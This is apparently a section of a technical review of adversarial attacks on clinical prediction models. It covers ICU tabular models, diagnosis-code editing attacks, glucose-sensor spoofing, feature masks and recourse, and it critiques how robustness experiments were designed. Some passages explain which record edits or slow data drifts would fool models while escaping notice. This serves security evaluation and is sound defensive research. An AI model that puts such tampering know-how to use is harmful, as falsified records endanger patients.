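Simonetto and colleagues tested five neural networks on the WiDS patients using CAA, an attack that tries the gradient attack CAPGD and then the evolutionary search MOEVA. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) included the dataset in a benchmark of more than 200 models. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) extended the tests to tree models and to networks that need no training on the hospital's data. The teams used the same patients as the earlier experiment but prepared the table differently.

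| Experiment | Features | Held fixed | Relations enforced | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathov and colleagues | 126 | 81 | None directly | Any legal change to the 45 free features |
| *Constrained Adaptive Attack* | 186 | Not in the dataset description | 30 | $L_2$ distance of 0.5 |
| *TabularBench* | 186 | Not in the dataset description | 31 in the main text, 30 in the appendix | $L_2$ distance of 0.5 |
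| Djilani and colleagues | 186 | Not in the dataset description | 31 in the main text, 30 in the appendix | $L_2$ distance of 0.5 |

If every column runs from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets the attack move one measurement by half its range, or nine measurements by a sixth of their range each. It also rules out any change to a yes-or-no entry, which would be a major difference from the earlier experiment, where about half of the altered features were categorical.

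The later experiments attacked only patients who died and whose death the model had predicted. A successful attack therefore makes a dying patient look likely to survive, and staff who use the model for triage could give that patient less attention. Mathov and colleagues do not say how they chose their 500 patients. If they chose at random, about 460 of the patients survived, and most of the successful attacks made a survivor look likely to die.

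Some attackers would want to raise the predicted risk of death. For example, a hospital whose regulator compares its actual deaths with the predicted number looks better if the predictions are higher. The later experiments did not test attacks in this direction, although the models were prone to false alarms before any attack. In *TabularBench*, fewer than three in ten of the patients whom one network flagged died.

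In the table below, clean accuracy is the share of deaths that each model predicted from unaltered rows, and robust accuracy is the share it still predicted under CAA. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the attack success rate among the deaths the model had predicted. The results for the first five models, all neural networks designed for tabular data, come from Simonetto and colleagues, and those for the other four come from Djilani and colleagues.

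| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| STG | 77.6% | 63.8% | 18% |
| RLN | 77.5% | 60.9% | 21% |
| VIME | 72.3% | 50.3% | 30% |
| TabTransformer | 75.5% | 45.9% | 39% |
| TabNet | 79.7% | 5.3% | 93% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 80.4% | 35.7% | 56% |
| Random forest | 49.3% | 11.0% | 78% |
| TabPFNv2 (foundation model) | 70.7% | 30.8% | 56% |
| TabICL (foundation model) | 75.5% | 30.5% | 60% |

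TabNet and STG predicted nearly the same share of deaths from unaltered rows, but under attack TabNet missed almost all of them and STG missed about a third. A hospital choosing between them by accuracy on unaltered rows would have picked TabNet by a narrow margin.

Djilani and colleagues also repeated the attack on the five networks, and every result was within 0.2 points of the original. This is weak replication because they reused the trained models and the attack. *TabularBench* gives the same robust accuracies, except that STG's is 50.3% instead of 63.8%. This is probably a copying error, since VIME's figure, in the next column, is also 50.3%.

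### Budgets and weak attacks

The later success rates are mostly far below 94.4%, and the budget probably explains much of the difference. Simonetto and colleagues also ran CAA with other budgets, which gave these robust accuracies:

| Model | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 | Budget 1.0 | Budget 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STG | 70.3% | 63.8% | 50.2% | 7.8% |
| RLN | 69.8% | 60.9% | 41.5% | 2.2% |
| VIME | 61.4% | 50.3% | 27.8% | 8.4% |
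| TabTransformer | 61.9% | 45.9% | 22.6% | 2.6% |
| TabNet | 29.4% | 5.3% | 1.9% | 5.2% |

With a budget of 5.0, the attack reversed between 88% and 97% of the correct predictions, depending on the network. That range includes the earlier 94.4%, from an attack with almost no limit. Fixed features therefore did not save any of these networks from an attacker who could change the remaining ones freely. (TabNet's robust accuracy should not rise when the budget grows from 1.0 to 5.0, so the search must have missed some adversarial examples.)

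A weak attack can make fixed features look more protective than they are. TabNet's robust accuracy was 79.7% against LowProFool, which is no loss, and 76.0% against C-PGD, the earlier gradient attack. BF\*, a search attack, ran for almost three hours and reduced accuracy to 73.1%. CAPGD reduced it to 10.2% in about five seconds.

Measured vulnerability also depends on how the attack searches for adversarial examples. When Simonetto and colleagues stopped the CAPGD attack from adapting its step size, TabNet's robust accuracy rose from 10.2% to 42.3%, even though the model and the permitted changes were the same.

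### Tree models under direct attack

A transferred attack can greatly understate a model's vulnerability. Djilani and colleagues directly attacked XGBoost, a boosted-tree program similar to LightGBM, using only its predicted probabilities, and reversed 56% of its correct predictions. Rows made for eight other models reversed between 9% and 29%. Mathov and colleagues' 27% for LightGBM lies within that range, so a direct attack on their model might also have succeeded far more often.

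The random forest's accuracy under attack depended heavily on the choice of surrogate. Rows made for TabNet reduced the forest's accuracy from 49.3% to 11.9%, almost as low as the 11.0% from a direct attack. Rows made for RLN reduced it only to 46.9%.

Part of the reason is that RLN was hard to fool. CAA leaves a patient's row unchanged if the attack fails or if the surrogate already gets that patient wrong, so only about 17% of the rows made for RLN were altered, compared with 74% of those for TabNet. A low transfer rate can therefore mean that few rows were altered in the first place. Altering many rows doesn't guarantee success, though, since the rows made for TabNet lowered RLN's accuracy by just 1.5 points.

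The random forest's low robust accuracy partly reflects its low accuracy before any attack, when it missed half of the deaths. It still scored best of the nine models on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which also takes false alarms into account. The forest may flag fewer patients than the other models, which would leave the patients it does flag closer to its threshold and easier to push below it.

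### Tabular foundation models

TabPFNv2 and TabICL are tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained on large numbers of artificial tables. To use one, a hospital supplies the new patient's row and a set of its own patients with known outcomes, called the context. The model predicts the new patient's outcome by comparison with the context, without being retrained. In these experiments, the context contained up to 10,000 patients.

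On the intensive-care data, CAA reversed 56% of correct predictions by TabPFNv2 and 60% by TabICL, both foundation models. Djilani and colleagues conclude that foundation models are significantly more vulnerable than specialised ones. Here, the two were significantly more vulnerable than STG, RLN, VIME and TabTransformer, but about as vulnerable as XGBoost and less vulnerable than the random forest and TabNet.

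The two foundation models may be less robust than these figures suggest. On the intensive-care data, their robust accuracy kept falling as Djilani and colleagues raised the number of MOEVA generations to 200, while extra generations made no difference for the five ordinary networks.

An outsider can obtain a foundation model but not the hospital patient records it uses as context, so the context might protect the model. Djilani and colleagues tested how much less effective an attack is without the exact context. They made adversarial rows using a copy of the model with a different context, then gave those rows to the original model.

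| What the attacker has | TabPFNv2 | TabICL |
|---|---|---|
| The exact context | 30.8% | 30.5% |
| 10,000 patients from the same training data | 35.4% | 40.3% |
| A tenth of the exact context | 36.9% | 50.4% |

The percentages are robust accuracies, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. Against TabPFNv2, an attacker with a tenth of the context did almost as much damage as one with all of it. Against TabICL, having only a tenth of the context reduced the damage by more than a third, but accuracy still fell by 25 percentage points. The substitute patients came from the same dataset as the real ones, so an attacker with only another hospital's records might be less effective.

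### What the mask itself contributes

None of these results isolates the effect of the mask. Doing so would require running the same attack twice on the same model and patients, with the same budget, once with the mask and once without it. The difference in robust accuracy would measure how much protection the fixed features provide.

*TabularBench* comes closest to answering this question. It compares each model's robust accuracy under attacks that ignore domain knowledge and attacks that respect it. Among models with standard training, robust accuracy under the first kind of attack did not predict robust accuracy under the second. However, domain knowledge also includes ranges, data types and relations between features, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference is due to fixed features.

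The formula for linear models gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. If a model has $n$ features with equal weights and the mask leaves $k$ of them free, the mask lengthens the shortest $L_2$ attack by a factor of

$$\frac{\|w\|_2}{\|m \odot w\|_2} = \sqrt{\frac{n}{k}}.$$

When 45 of 126 features are free, the necessary change is only 1.67 times as large as when all are free, even though almost two-thirds of the features are fixed. Under $L_\infty$, it is $n/k$, or 2.8, times as large. Under $L_0$, the mask has no effect on a patient whose prediction flips when one free feature changes.

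If the five networks had a mask of these proportions and behaved like such a model, removing the mask would be equivalent to raising the budget from 0.5 to 0.84. In the experiments, raising the budget to 1.0 lowered robust accuracy by 3 to 23 points, so removing the mask would have lowered it by somewhat less. Real networks are not linear and their weights are not equal, so this is only a guess at the size of the effect, and a paired experiment could easily contradict it.

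### Why fixing most features may not protect a model

Many clinical measurements carry the same information. When the kidneys fail, creatinine and urea both rise and urine output usually falls. A model that uses all three can give weight to each, so an attacker who cannot change creatinine can change urea instead.

Two invented models predict death from ten standardised measurements of kidney function. Model C gives creatinine a weight of 1 and the other nine measurements a weight of 0, while Model D gives all ten a weight of 0.1. Both score a patient 0.2 above the threshold. The table gives the smallest change, in $L_2$ norm, that reverses each model's prediction.

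| Features held fixed | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| Six, including creatinine | No attack possible | 1.0 |
| Six, not including creatinine | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Fixing creatinine protects model C completely, while fixing any number of the other features gives it no protection. Model D is harder to attack than model C when every feature can change, but no choice of six fixed features makes it safe. The attack then requires lowering each of the four free measurements by half a standard deviation.

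The mask does protect a patient if the free features together cannot move the score far enough. For a linear model, let $r_j$ be the furthest that the actor could realistically move feature $j$ in the harmful direction. The prediction is safe from that actor if

$$\sum_{j\ \text{free}} |w_j|\, r_j < s,$$

where $s$ is the distance of the score above the threshold. If nobody can lower model D's four free measurements by more than 0.4 standard deviations, the score can fall by at most 0.16, which is less than 0.2. The patient is then safe without any further search.

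A similar check works for a single decision tree. The tester follows the patient's own branch at each question about a fixed feature and both branches at each question about an alterable one. If every endpoint reached this way predicts death, no change to the alterable features can reverse the prediction. For a forest, the check is stricter than necessary, because the worst endpoints of two trees may require different values of the same feature.

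If a model uses only fixed features, altering the others cannot change its predictions. Mathov and colleagues mention training such a model as a naive defence. In intensive care, this would mean discarding most of the measurements that show how ill the patient is.

Redundancy also affects how testers should prepare their data. When several features had correlations above 0.95 or below −0.95, Mathov and colleagues kept one at random and dropped the others. If one of the group was fixed and another alterable, the random choice determined whether an attacker could alter the information they shared. Testers should instead keep the features that the deployed model uses.

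The networks in the later experiments were all subject to the same constraints, yet CAA reversed 18% of STG's correct predictions and 93% of TabNet's. Knowing which features are fixed is therefore not enough to predict a model's robustness. STG can ignore some inputs, so it may rely heavily on a few fixed ones, as model C does when creatinine is fixed. However, TabNet also selects its inputs, and the experiments did not examine which features either network used.

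### Who decided what was fixed?

Mathov and colleagues give the number of immutable features for the intensive-care data, but they do not list the 81 features or say who chose them. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the attack removed a chronic disease, changed the type of ward or lowered a blood pressure. This matters more because about half of the altered features were categorical, and categorical features in intensive care are often facts about a patient's history.

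The later papers describe the intensive-care data in less detail than the other datasets. Simonetto and colleagues report 19 fixed features for the loan data and 324 of 756 for network traffic, but give no number for the intensive-care data. The public software for *TabularBench* includes metadata and constraints for each dataset, so a clinician reviewing the list of fixed features would have to start there.

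For loans, a feature is immutable if the lender controls it. This rule implies that the borrower is the one changing features, so a reader can judge whether each feature is classified correctly. The intensive-care experiments have no such rule, and their list fixes 81 of 126 features. A sedated patient could change almost none of the features, too few for an attack, while an intruder with write access could change all of them. The list must therefore be based on some other actor, perhaps a member of staff.

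Itzhakev and colleagues do say where their list came from: a domain expert marked 45 of 74 intensive-care features as mutable. The earlier list also leaves 45 features free, which suggests that the two may be related. But the newer list fixes 39% of its features and the earlier one fixes 64%, so someone comparing only the percentages would think the two teams disagreed sharply.

A clinician would probably accept some of the features likely to be listed as immutable, such as age, and question others. Mathov and colleagues use height as an example of an immutable feature. In intensive care, staff often estimate the height of an unconscious patient, so the recorded value depends partly on who made the estimate. Staff also control treatment. If a column records whether the patient is on a ventilator, a doctor can change it truthfully by starting or stopping ventilation.

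A mask that only marks features as fixed or free leaves out limits on how some measurements can change. Intensive-care tables often store the highest and lowest value of a measurement from the first day. An extra blood test can only raise the recorded maximum or lower the minimum, because earlier results stay on the record. Ordering fewer tests can lower the maximum or raise the minimum, but only if the doctor decides before the extreme value appears. A mask that marks both columns as free would let an attack lower a maximum that the laboratory has already reported, which no later test could do.

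## What counts as alterable in diagnosis codes and records over time?

Every value in a record kept over time has a date, and nobody can change what was true of the patient before today. The mask therefore needs an entry for each feature at each visit or hour. Let $m_{j,s}(a,t)$ be the entry for feature $j$ at time $s$. For any past $s$, it can be 1 only if the actor can edit the stored record, so it is 0 for an actor who can only treat the patient. For example, a woman who starts a diet in October can lower her October glucose but not her June reading, while a clerk with permission to amend old entries could change both recorded values.

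Earlier values also limit later ones. Even when the kidneys stop working, creatinine seldom rises much faster than 1.5 mg/dL a day, so a patient with 1.0 this morning does not truly have 4.0 this evening. A tester can write this limit as

$$|x_{j,s+1} - x_{j,s}| \le r_j\,\Delta t,$$

where $r_j$ is the fastest plausible change and $\Delta t$ the time between the two measurements. The rule applies only to true changes. If somebody swaps two tubes of blood, the recorded creatinine can jump from 1.0 to 4.0 within an hour.

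Each visit has an unordered set of diagnosis codes, which have no size to limit in this way. An edit adds, removes or replaces a code.

### Hourly measurements in intensive care

Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, used an attack to find the measurements where an error would do the most damage, so that staff could take extra care with them. Their model, a long short-term memory network (LSTM), processed each record hour by hour, carrying forward a summary of the earlier hours. It predicted death in hospital from 37,559 intensive-care records, with an AUC of 0.91. Each record had six vital signs and 13 laboratory results over 48 hours. The model did not use the demographic details in the source database, so the attack had no age or sex to hold fixed.

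The attack looks for an altered record $\tilde{X}$ that minimises

$$\max\{Z_{\text{old}}(\tilde{X}) - Z_{\text{new}}(\tilde{X}),\ 0\} + \lambda \sum_{j,s} |\tilde{X}_{j,s} - X_{j,s}|,$$

where $Z_{\text{old}}$ and $Z_{\text{new}}$ are the model's scores for its original answer and for the wrong one. The first term reaches zero when the wrong answer catches up. The second charges for every change, which pushes the least useful changes to exactly zero and leaves only a few altered cells. Sun and colleagues wanted few changes because altering many entries at once could amount to giving the patient a new disease.

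For more than half of the patients whom the model had correctly predicted would survive, the attack could reverse the prediction by changing about 3% of the record. No change exceeded 0.15 on a scale where each measurement runs from 0 to 1. A record has $19 \times 48 = 912$ cells, so 3% is about 27 of them. Turning a predicted death into a predicted survival was harder. The measurements with the highest susceptibility scores also differed by direction:

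| Rank | Survival changed to death | Death changed to survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sodium (0.64) | Creatinine (1.95) |
| 2 | Carbon dioxide in arterial blood (0.61) | Sodium (1.48) |
| 3 | Bicarbonate (0.57) | Lactate (0.72) |
| 4 | Glucose (0.51) | Bicarbonate (0.56) |
| 5 | Creatinine (0.46) | pH (0.54) |

The score for each hour is the share of patients whose measurement the attack changed, multiplied by the largest change it made in any patient. A measurement's total score is the sum over all 48 hours. A measurement that the attack changes often and by a large amount scores high, although staff might have more reason to worry about one where a tiny error flips the prediction. Because the score uses the largest change, a single unusual patient can raise it.

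The attack mostly changed measurements from recent hours. Carbon dioxide, albumin and glucose were most susceptible in the final hour, while respiratory rate, oxygen saturation and sodium tended to be more susceptible earlier. In two sample patients, a sodium reading that was too high between hours 38 and 44 pushed the model towards predicting survival, but the same error in hour 48 pushed it towards predicting death. A tester who models changes made by a doctor or a faulty analyser in the final hour could allow only the change in hour 48.

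Sun and colleagues note that they did not enforce strict constraints, and many of the altered records probably could not arise from a measurement error. One reason is that laboratories do not usually measure creatinine every hour, and the study filled the missing hours with the patient's own average. Suppose a patient has two results in 48 hours, 1.0 and 1.4 mg/dL. The other 46 hours are then filled with 1.2. If the laboratory had misreported the second result as 1.8, all 46 would be filled with 1.4. An attack that changes only one of the filled hours alters a number that no laboratory produced. Filled values are derived features, so a realistic attack would change the two measured results and recompute the filled values.

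The measurements also depend on each other within the hour. Acidity, bicarbonate and carbon dioxide obey

$$\text{pH} = 6.1 + \log_{10}\frac{\text{bicarbonate}}{0.03 \times \text{carbon dioxide}}.$$

With a bicarbonate of 24 mmol/L and a carbon dioxide pressure of 40 mmHg, the pH is 7.40. If a patient's carbon dioxide pressure rises to 50 mmHg and bicarbonate stays the same, the pH must fall to 7.30. All three were inputs to the model, and a penalty on the number of changes favors attacks that change only one of them.

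The size of the changes is easier to defend. Sun and colleagues discarded outliers, so the full range of each measurement is at most four times the range of its middle half. If the middle half of sodium values spans 5 mmol/L, the full range is up to 20 mmol/L and a change of 0.15 is up to 3 mmol/L, which is a believable error. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) is less careful about what scaled changes mean in real units. It scales its inputs to run from −1 to 1 and describes changes of 1.5 to 2.0 as significant but still medically plausible, even though a change of 2.0 can move any answer or test result from one end of its range to the other.

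*Susceptible Temporal Patterns Discovery* (2021) continued the work on the same database with an attack that exploits the order of events. It again aimed to tell staff what to monitor. Changing readings from past hours is legitimate for that purpose, since an old reading may well have been wrong when taken.

### Adding, removing and replacing codes

An attack on diagnosis codes can make a much larger clinical change with a single edit. How easily someone could make that edit depends on its type and on whether the visit is still open:

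| Edit | Who could make it | What might contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Add a diagnosis to the current visit | A clinician or coder, before the record closes | No test or treatment for the condition |
| Add a diagnosis to a past visit | Someone who can amend closed records | The amendment log, the bill already sent, later visits |
| Remove a recorded diagnosis | Someone who can amend closed records, or a coder if the visit is open | Drugs, procedures and later visits for the same condition |
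| Replace a diagnosis with a related one | A coder, if the notes leave room for both | The notes, and drugs that suit only one of the two |

Removing a cancer diagnosis convincingly is much harder than adding a billing code, because the record may still contain a biopsy, an operation, chemotherapy and years of follow-up scans. The diagnosis code is also often repeated at each of those visits.

Attack designers have mostly tried to limit the number of edits. *Longitudinal Adversarial Attack on Electronic Health Records Data* (An, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAVA, which alters coded features at particular visits. It chooses them by combining their influence on the prediction with the model's attention, the weights that determine how much the model draws on each part of the record. LAVA is designed to make as few changes as possible and to keep the likelihood of detection low. For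 models that use attention, it reduced the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.5 to 0.08. This measure is higher when a model ranks patients who have the outcome above the others. Random ranking scores about the share of patients who have the outcome, so whether 0.08 is worse than chance depends on how common the outcome was.

Unlike LAVA, which needs at least some access to the model's internals, *MedAttacker* (Ye, Luo and colleagues, 2021) only queries the model for its predicted risk. It first estimates how much each visit contributes by comparing the risk predicted from the history up to and including that visit with the risk predicted without that visit. It then selects a code within a visit and replaces it with another from the same category of ICD-9, an older version of the international list of diagnoses. The attack limits the number of replacements but can change any past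 visit.

Codes in the same category can describe quite different patients. In ICD-9, type 2 diabetes is 250.00 and type 1 is 250.01. Changing the first code to the second counts as one small edit, but people with type 1 diabetes need insulin to survive, so the new code makes little sense in a record that shows years of metformin and no insulin.

### Scoring an edit for clinical meaning

In *SurvAttack*, Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues (2024) tried to exclude such swaps. They attacked survival models, which estimate the time until an event, here acute kidney injury. The data covered 77,809 patients with five visits each and an average of 66 diagnosis and drug codes. SurvAttack may add, remove or replace codes in any of the five visits, and it has access only to the model's predictions.

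It controls the edits in three ways:

1. A new code must be a sibling of an existing code, meaning that both belong to the same narrow group in a medical classification. The sibling must also appear in more than 75% of cases where the existing code appears.
2. A separate neural network converts the original and altered histories into lists of numbers. Their similarity, measured by the angle between the two lists, must stay at 0.90 or above.
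3. Each possible edit receives a score of $\Delta F \cdot e^{\lambda\,SI}$, where $\Delta F$ is its effect on the prediction and $SI$ the similarity it leaves. The attack tries the highest scores first.

The main outcome was the concordance index, the share of comparable patient pairs that the model ranks in the right order. Random ranking scores 0.5, and a score of zero means the model ranks every pair in the wrong order.

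| Model | No attack | Random edits | SurvAttack, similarity left out of the score | SurvAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoxCC | 0.711 | 0.641 | 0.092 | 0.084 |
| DeepSurv | 0.693 | 0.564 | 0.072 | 0.057 |
| N-MTLR | 0.624 | 0.475 | 0.299 | 0.059 |
| DeepHit | 0.653 | 0.332 | 0.070 | 0.069 |

Scoring for similarity did not weaken the attack. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues explain that it postpones the edits most likely to breach the similarity limit and end the attack early. But to get these figures, an attacker must edit the records of all 3,549 test patients and know the order in which they actually became ill. Someone who wants to move one patient up a queue would change the index much less, and might need only a few edits.

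The co-occurrence rule works better for additions than for replacements. If 80 of every 100 patients with code A also have code B, adding B to a record with A is plausible. Replacing A with B leaves B without A, and the rule doesn't measure how many real patients have B alone of the two. The rule also doesn't account for order, so two codes can pass even if one always comes years before the other.

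The similarity limit also seems lenient. SurvAttack made 11 edits to one patient's history of 44 codes, and the edited history still scored 0.96 for similarity. The first visit had only one code, and the attack replaced it. In the last visit, it replaced barbiturates with benzodiazepines, another class of sedative. The co-occurrence figure printed beside this example is for two classes of blood-pressure drug, so it does not support the swap. The network that measures similarity was trained to predict survival, so it may fail to detect a clinically absurd edit that has little bearing on survival.

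The adversarial attacks most often added a heart attack code, which appeared in 12.4% of them. A code added this way comes without the blood tests, ECG and new drugs that would normally accompany a real heart attack. Hypertension was the second most frequently removed diagnosis. If the patient's blood-pressure tablets stay in the record, a pharmacist could notice that no diagnosis explains them.

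About 63% of additions, 52% of removals and 55% of replacements were in the fifth and last visit. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues conclude that this visit matters most to the models' predictions. Another possible explanation is that it contains more codes. In the patient above, it had 34 of the 44 codes and seven of the 11 edits, while the fourth visit had five codes and three edits. The remaining 37% to 48% of edits, depending on the type, altered visits that had already ended, so an actor who can only work on the current visit could not make them.

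### An edit that a later visit contradicts

An edit can fit its own visit perfectly and still be impossible. Suppose that an invented model predicts pancreatitis, which gallstones can cause, and puts a man's risk at 55%, above a threshold of 50%. His record has 11 entries:

| Visit | Diagnoses, procedures and drugs |
|---|---|
| 1, March 2022 | High blood pressure; amlodipine |
| 2, January 2023 | Abdominal pain; gallstones; ultrasound scan |
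| 3, August 2023 | High blood pressure; amlodipine |
| 4, May 2024 | Inflamed gallbladder; antibiotics |
| 5, October 2024 | Abdominal pain; ultrasound scan |

An attack adds "gallbladder removed" to visit 2, and the predicted risk falls to 46%. Visit 2 still looks plausible on its own, because surgeons often remove the gallbladder of a patient with painful gallstones. But visit 4, 16 months later, records an inflamed gallbladder, which the man could not have if his gallbladder had been removed. A measure of overall similarity could easily miss this contradiction, because all the original entries are still there.

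The missing rule is that an event which cannot be undone excludes certain codes from then on. If $r$ is the removal of an organ and $q$ a disease of that organ, then

$$r \in v_n \ \Rightarrow\ q \notin v_k \quad \text{for every } k > n,$$

where $v_n$ is the set of codes at visit $n$. To obey this rule, the attack must also delete the inflamed gallbladder from visit 4. That leaves the antibiotics unexplained, so a convincing forgery deletes them too. One edit has become three, and an attack with a limit of two would fail.

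The same addition in visit 5 contradicts nothing in the record, because there is no later visit. It would still be false unless an operation took place, and someone could detect that by checking the hospital's theatre list. A model that takes only codes as input would not have that list. Whether such an edit is feasible therefore depends on which other systems someone compares with the record.

Most traces in a record are weaker evidence than a missing organ. If an attack changes a cancer diagnosis to a benign growth and leaves the operation in the record, the result is unusual but possible, because surgeons sometimes operate on suspected cancers that turn out to be benign. A tester can forbid impossible sequences and limit how improbable the others may be.

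### An attacker who can reach one sensor

With a connected device, an attacker may be able to change only one input, but can do so as each new value arrives. *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2024) studies a system that forecasts glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead and uses the forecast to recommend insulin. It assumes that the attacker can interfere with the glucose sensor's readings on their way to the patient's phone. Finger-prick readings, carbohydrate intake and insulin doses are fixed, although the attacker can see them. A mask does not record which inputs the attacker can see, but this visibility matters because knowing the insulin doses helps an attacker choose a glucose value that produces the wrong forecast.

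The experiment used stored data from six people with type 1 diabetes, with readings about five minutes apart. It used a published forecasting model in place of the confidential commercial one, and nobody received insulin based on the results. The attack fed the model false readings to make it forecast high glucose when the patient's glucose was normal or low, an error that could lead to a dangerous insulin overdose. The false readings stayed between 125 and 499 mg/dL when the patient was fasting and between 180 and 499 mg/dL after a meal. The upper limit was the highest reading in the data.

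Attack success varied widely between patients. A follow-up, *Learning from the Good Ones* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2025), gives the success rates for readings that were actually normal. In the most vulnerable patients, the rates reached 100% when fasting and 97.9% after meals. In others, they were as low as 67.4% and 44.2%. Fixing every other input therefore protected some patients considerably and others hardly at all.

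These results reflect trust in the sensor more than a quirk of the model. A model given a false reading of 200 mg/dL ought to predict high glucose, and a doctor given the same reading would probably do the same. A better model might therefore be no safer, but comparing the sensor's reading with the finger-prick reading, which the attacker cannot alter, could reveal the error.

The limits that Elnawawy and colleagues list apply to each reading separately, so they would allow glucose to rise from 90 to 180 mg/dL in five minutes. Real glucose rarely changes by more than about 4 mg/dL a minute. A test that also limited the rate of change might therefore find lower success rates.

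The 2025 paper extended the attack to 12 patients and classed three of them as less vulnerable. Two of the three had the highest proportions of normal readings in their groups, but with so few patients this may be chance. Elnawawy and colleagues also weighted each wrong forecast by its danger, with a weight of 64 for mistaking low glucose for high and 2 for mistaking normal glucose for low. An attack success rate alone would count these two errors equally. The team chose the weights itself because it had no access to specialists.

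The sensors an attacker can reach depend on the equipment each patient owns. *SAM*, a method for analysing medical devices at the design stage, treats every connected device as a possible source of false data and searches databases of known vulnerabilities for ways to reach the model. Its output could help a tester decide which mask entries to set to 1.

### Changes that build up over time

An attacker who alters data as they arrive cannot go back and improve an earlier change. *INTARG* (2026) models this situation for general forecasting, with no clinical data. Its attacker keeps only a limited stretch of recent history and decides at each step whether to interfere. The attacker increased the forecasting error by a factor of up to 2.42 while intervening at fewer than 10% of time steps. An attack that searches the whole series in advance might do more damage, but it would represent someone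 editing an archive rather than interfering with a live sensor.

*The Ontological Attack Surface*, a preprint dated 31 July 2026 that has not been peer reviewed, argues that testers should start from the ways coded data already misrepresent patients. An attacker could deliberately increase these distortions, for example by using more vague codes. The preprint reports that 31.2% of code assignments in 275 real hospital admissions were unspecified. In a simulation with 1,000 synthetic patients, a small distortion that grew steadily raised total error from 0.31 to 2.94, while one large false entry raised it only to 0.39.

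The simulation assumes that errors feed back into later data, so it is not evidence that hospitals are vulnerable in this way. But the argument does reveal a weakness in limits on the rate of change. If a rule allows creatinine to rise by 0.1 mg/dL between daily tests, a false record can go from 1.0 to 2.0 mg/dL in ten days within the rule. To exclude that drift, a tester also needs to limit the total change over a longer period, and that limit must be loose enough to include patients whose kidneys really are failing slowly.

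## When does changing a feature change the patient's true condition?

When a patient's recorded creatinine climbs for ten days, the kidneys may be failing or someone may be gradually falsifying the record. The correct prediction is different in each case, and knowing that creatinine is alterable does not help to tell them apart. The same problem arises with a single number. For example, a man's fasting glucose of 106 mg/dL is above normal but below 126, the usual threshold for diabetes. If his glucose rises to 160 over two years, he has developed diabetes, and a model that starts to flag him is right. If a clerk mistypes 106 as 160, the model receives the same row apart from his age, but the flag is an error because he does not have diabetes.

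A mask cannot ensure that an attack preserves the label, meaning that the correct answer for the patient stays the same. True changes and changes to the record can each leave that answer alone or alter it:

| | Correct answer stays the same | Correct answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| True value changes | Paracetamol lowers a patient's fever, but her infection continues | A man's glucose rises from 106 to 160 and he develops diabetes |
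| Only the record changes | A clerk types 160 instead of 106 | Someone deletes a penicillin allergy, and a doctor then prescribes penicillin |

If a change to a feature leaves the patient's true condition the same but turns a correct prediction into a wrong one, the altered row is an adversarial example. If the change alters the true condition, a new prediction may be correct and the old one may be wrong. A tester who counts every changed prediction as a failure would therefore penalise a model for correctly predicting a new illness.

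Editing a record cannot give a patient a disease, so a tester who studies tampering with a diagnostic classifier can normally assume that the true label stays the same. This assumption can fail for models that predict future outcomes, because staff act on the record and their actions affect the outcome. Deleting an allergy from the record, for example, raises the patient's real risk of a fatal reaction because her doctor no longer knows about the allergy.

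Requiring the altered row to be plausible for the patient's true class, as Mathov and colleagues do, does not preserve the label either. Suppose that 2% of people with diabetes and 4% of people without it have a certain kind of row. If the plausibility threshold is 1%, an attack can move a patient with diabetes to such a row. But if 10% of the population has diabetes, about 95% of the real people with that kind of row do not have it. If the patient's true values have changed to match the row, she may well not have diabetes.

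### Recourse as an integer program

Much of the work on actionability began with people whom a model had turned down, for example for a loan. Recourse is a set of actions by which such a person could really obtain a better decision. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, wrote that nobody had formally studied it in machine learning. They look for the cheapest action $a$ that gives a person with features $x$ the desired outcome, written as +1:

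$$\min_a\ \text{cost}(a; x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+a) = +1, \quad a \in A(x).$$

The set $A(x)$ contains the actions open to a person with features $x$. For an immutable feature, the only permitted change is zero. Other features are conditionally immutable, meaning they are fixed only for some people. For example, someone who has a doctorate cannot lose it.

For a linear model with weights $w$, Ustun and colleagues turn this into an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The user lists the permitted changes $a_{jk}$ to each actionable feature $j$ and gives each a cost $c_{jk}$. A variable $v_{jk}$ is 1 if the solver selects that change and 0 otherwise. The solver then minimises

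$$\sum_j \sum_k c_{jk} v_{jk} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j w_j \sum_k a_{jk} v_{jk} \ge -w^{\top}x \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_k v_{jk} \le 1 \ \text{ for each } j.$$

The first constraint raises the score far enough to change the decision. The second allows at most one change per feature.

The woman in the first diabetes example has a score of 0.18 and wants to lose her flag, so her changes must lower the score by more than 0.18. Suppose that she has four options:

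| Change | Fall in score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose down 2 mg/dL | 0.10 | 1 |
| Glucose down 4 mg/dL | 0.20 | 3 |
| Blood pressure down 5 mmHg | 0.10 | 1 |
| Blood pressure down 10 mmHg | 0.20 | 3 |

The solver chooses the two small changes, which together give an objective value of 2 and bring her score to −0.02. She would still have diabetes after making both, so the recourse that minimizes the objective is also an adversarial example. The program has no term for her true condition.

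Ustun and colleagues recognise this danger in lending. If a borrower is likely to default, telling her how to get the model to approve her loan could harm her unless the changes she makes also leave her more able to repay. They suggest listing all the actions that would change the decision and keeping those that probably also change the true outcome.

The program is still useful to a tester because, unlike a failed attack, it can prove that no permitted action works. In the experiments, the solver found the optimal action or proved that none would work in less than 0.1 seconds. The proof covers only linear models and the options that the user listed. For other models, a linear approximation can suggest actions but cannot prove that none would work.

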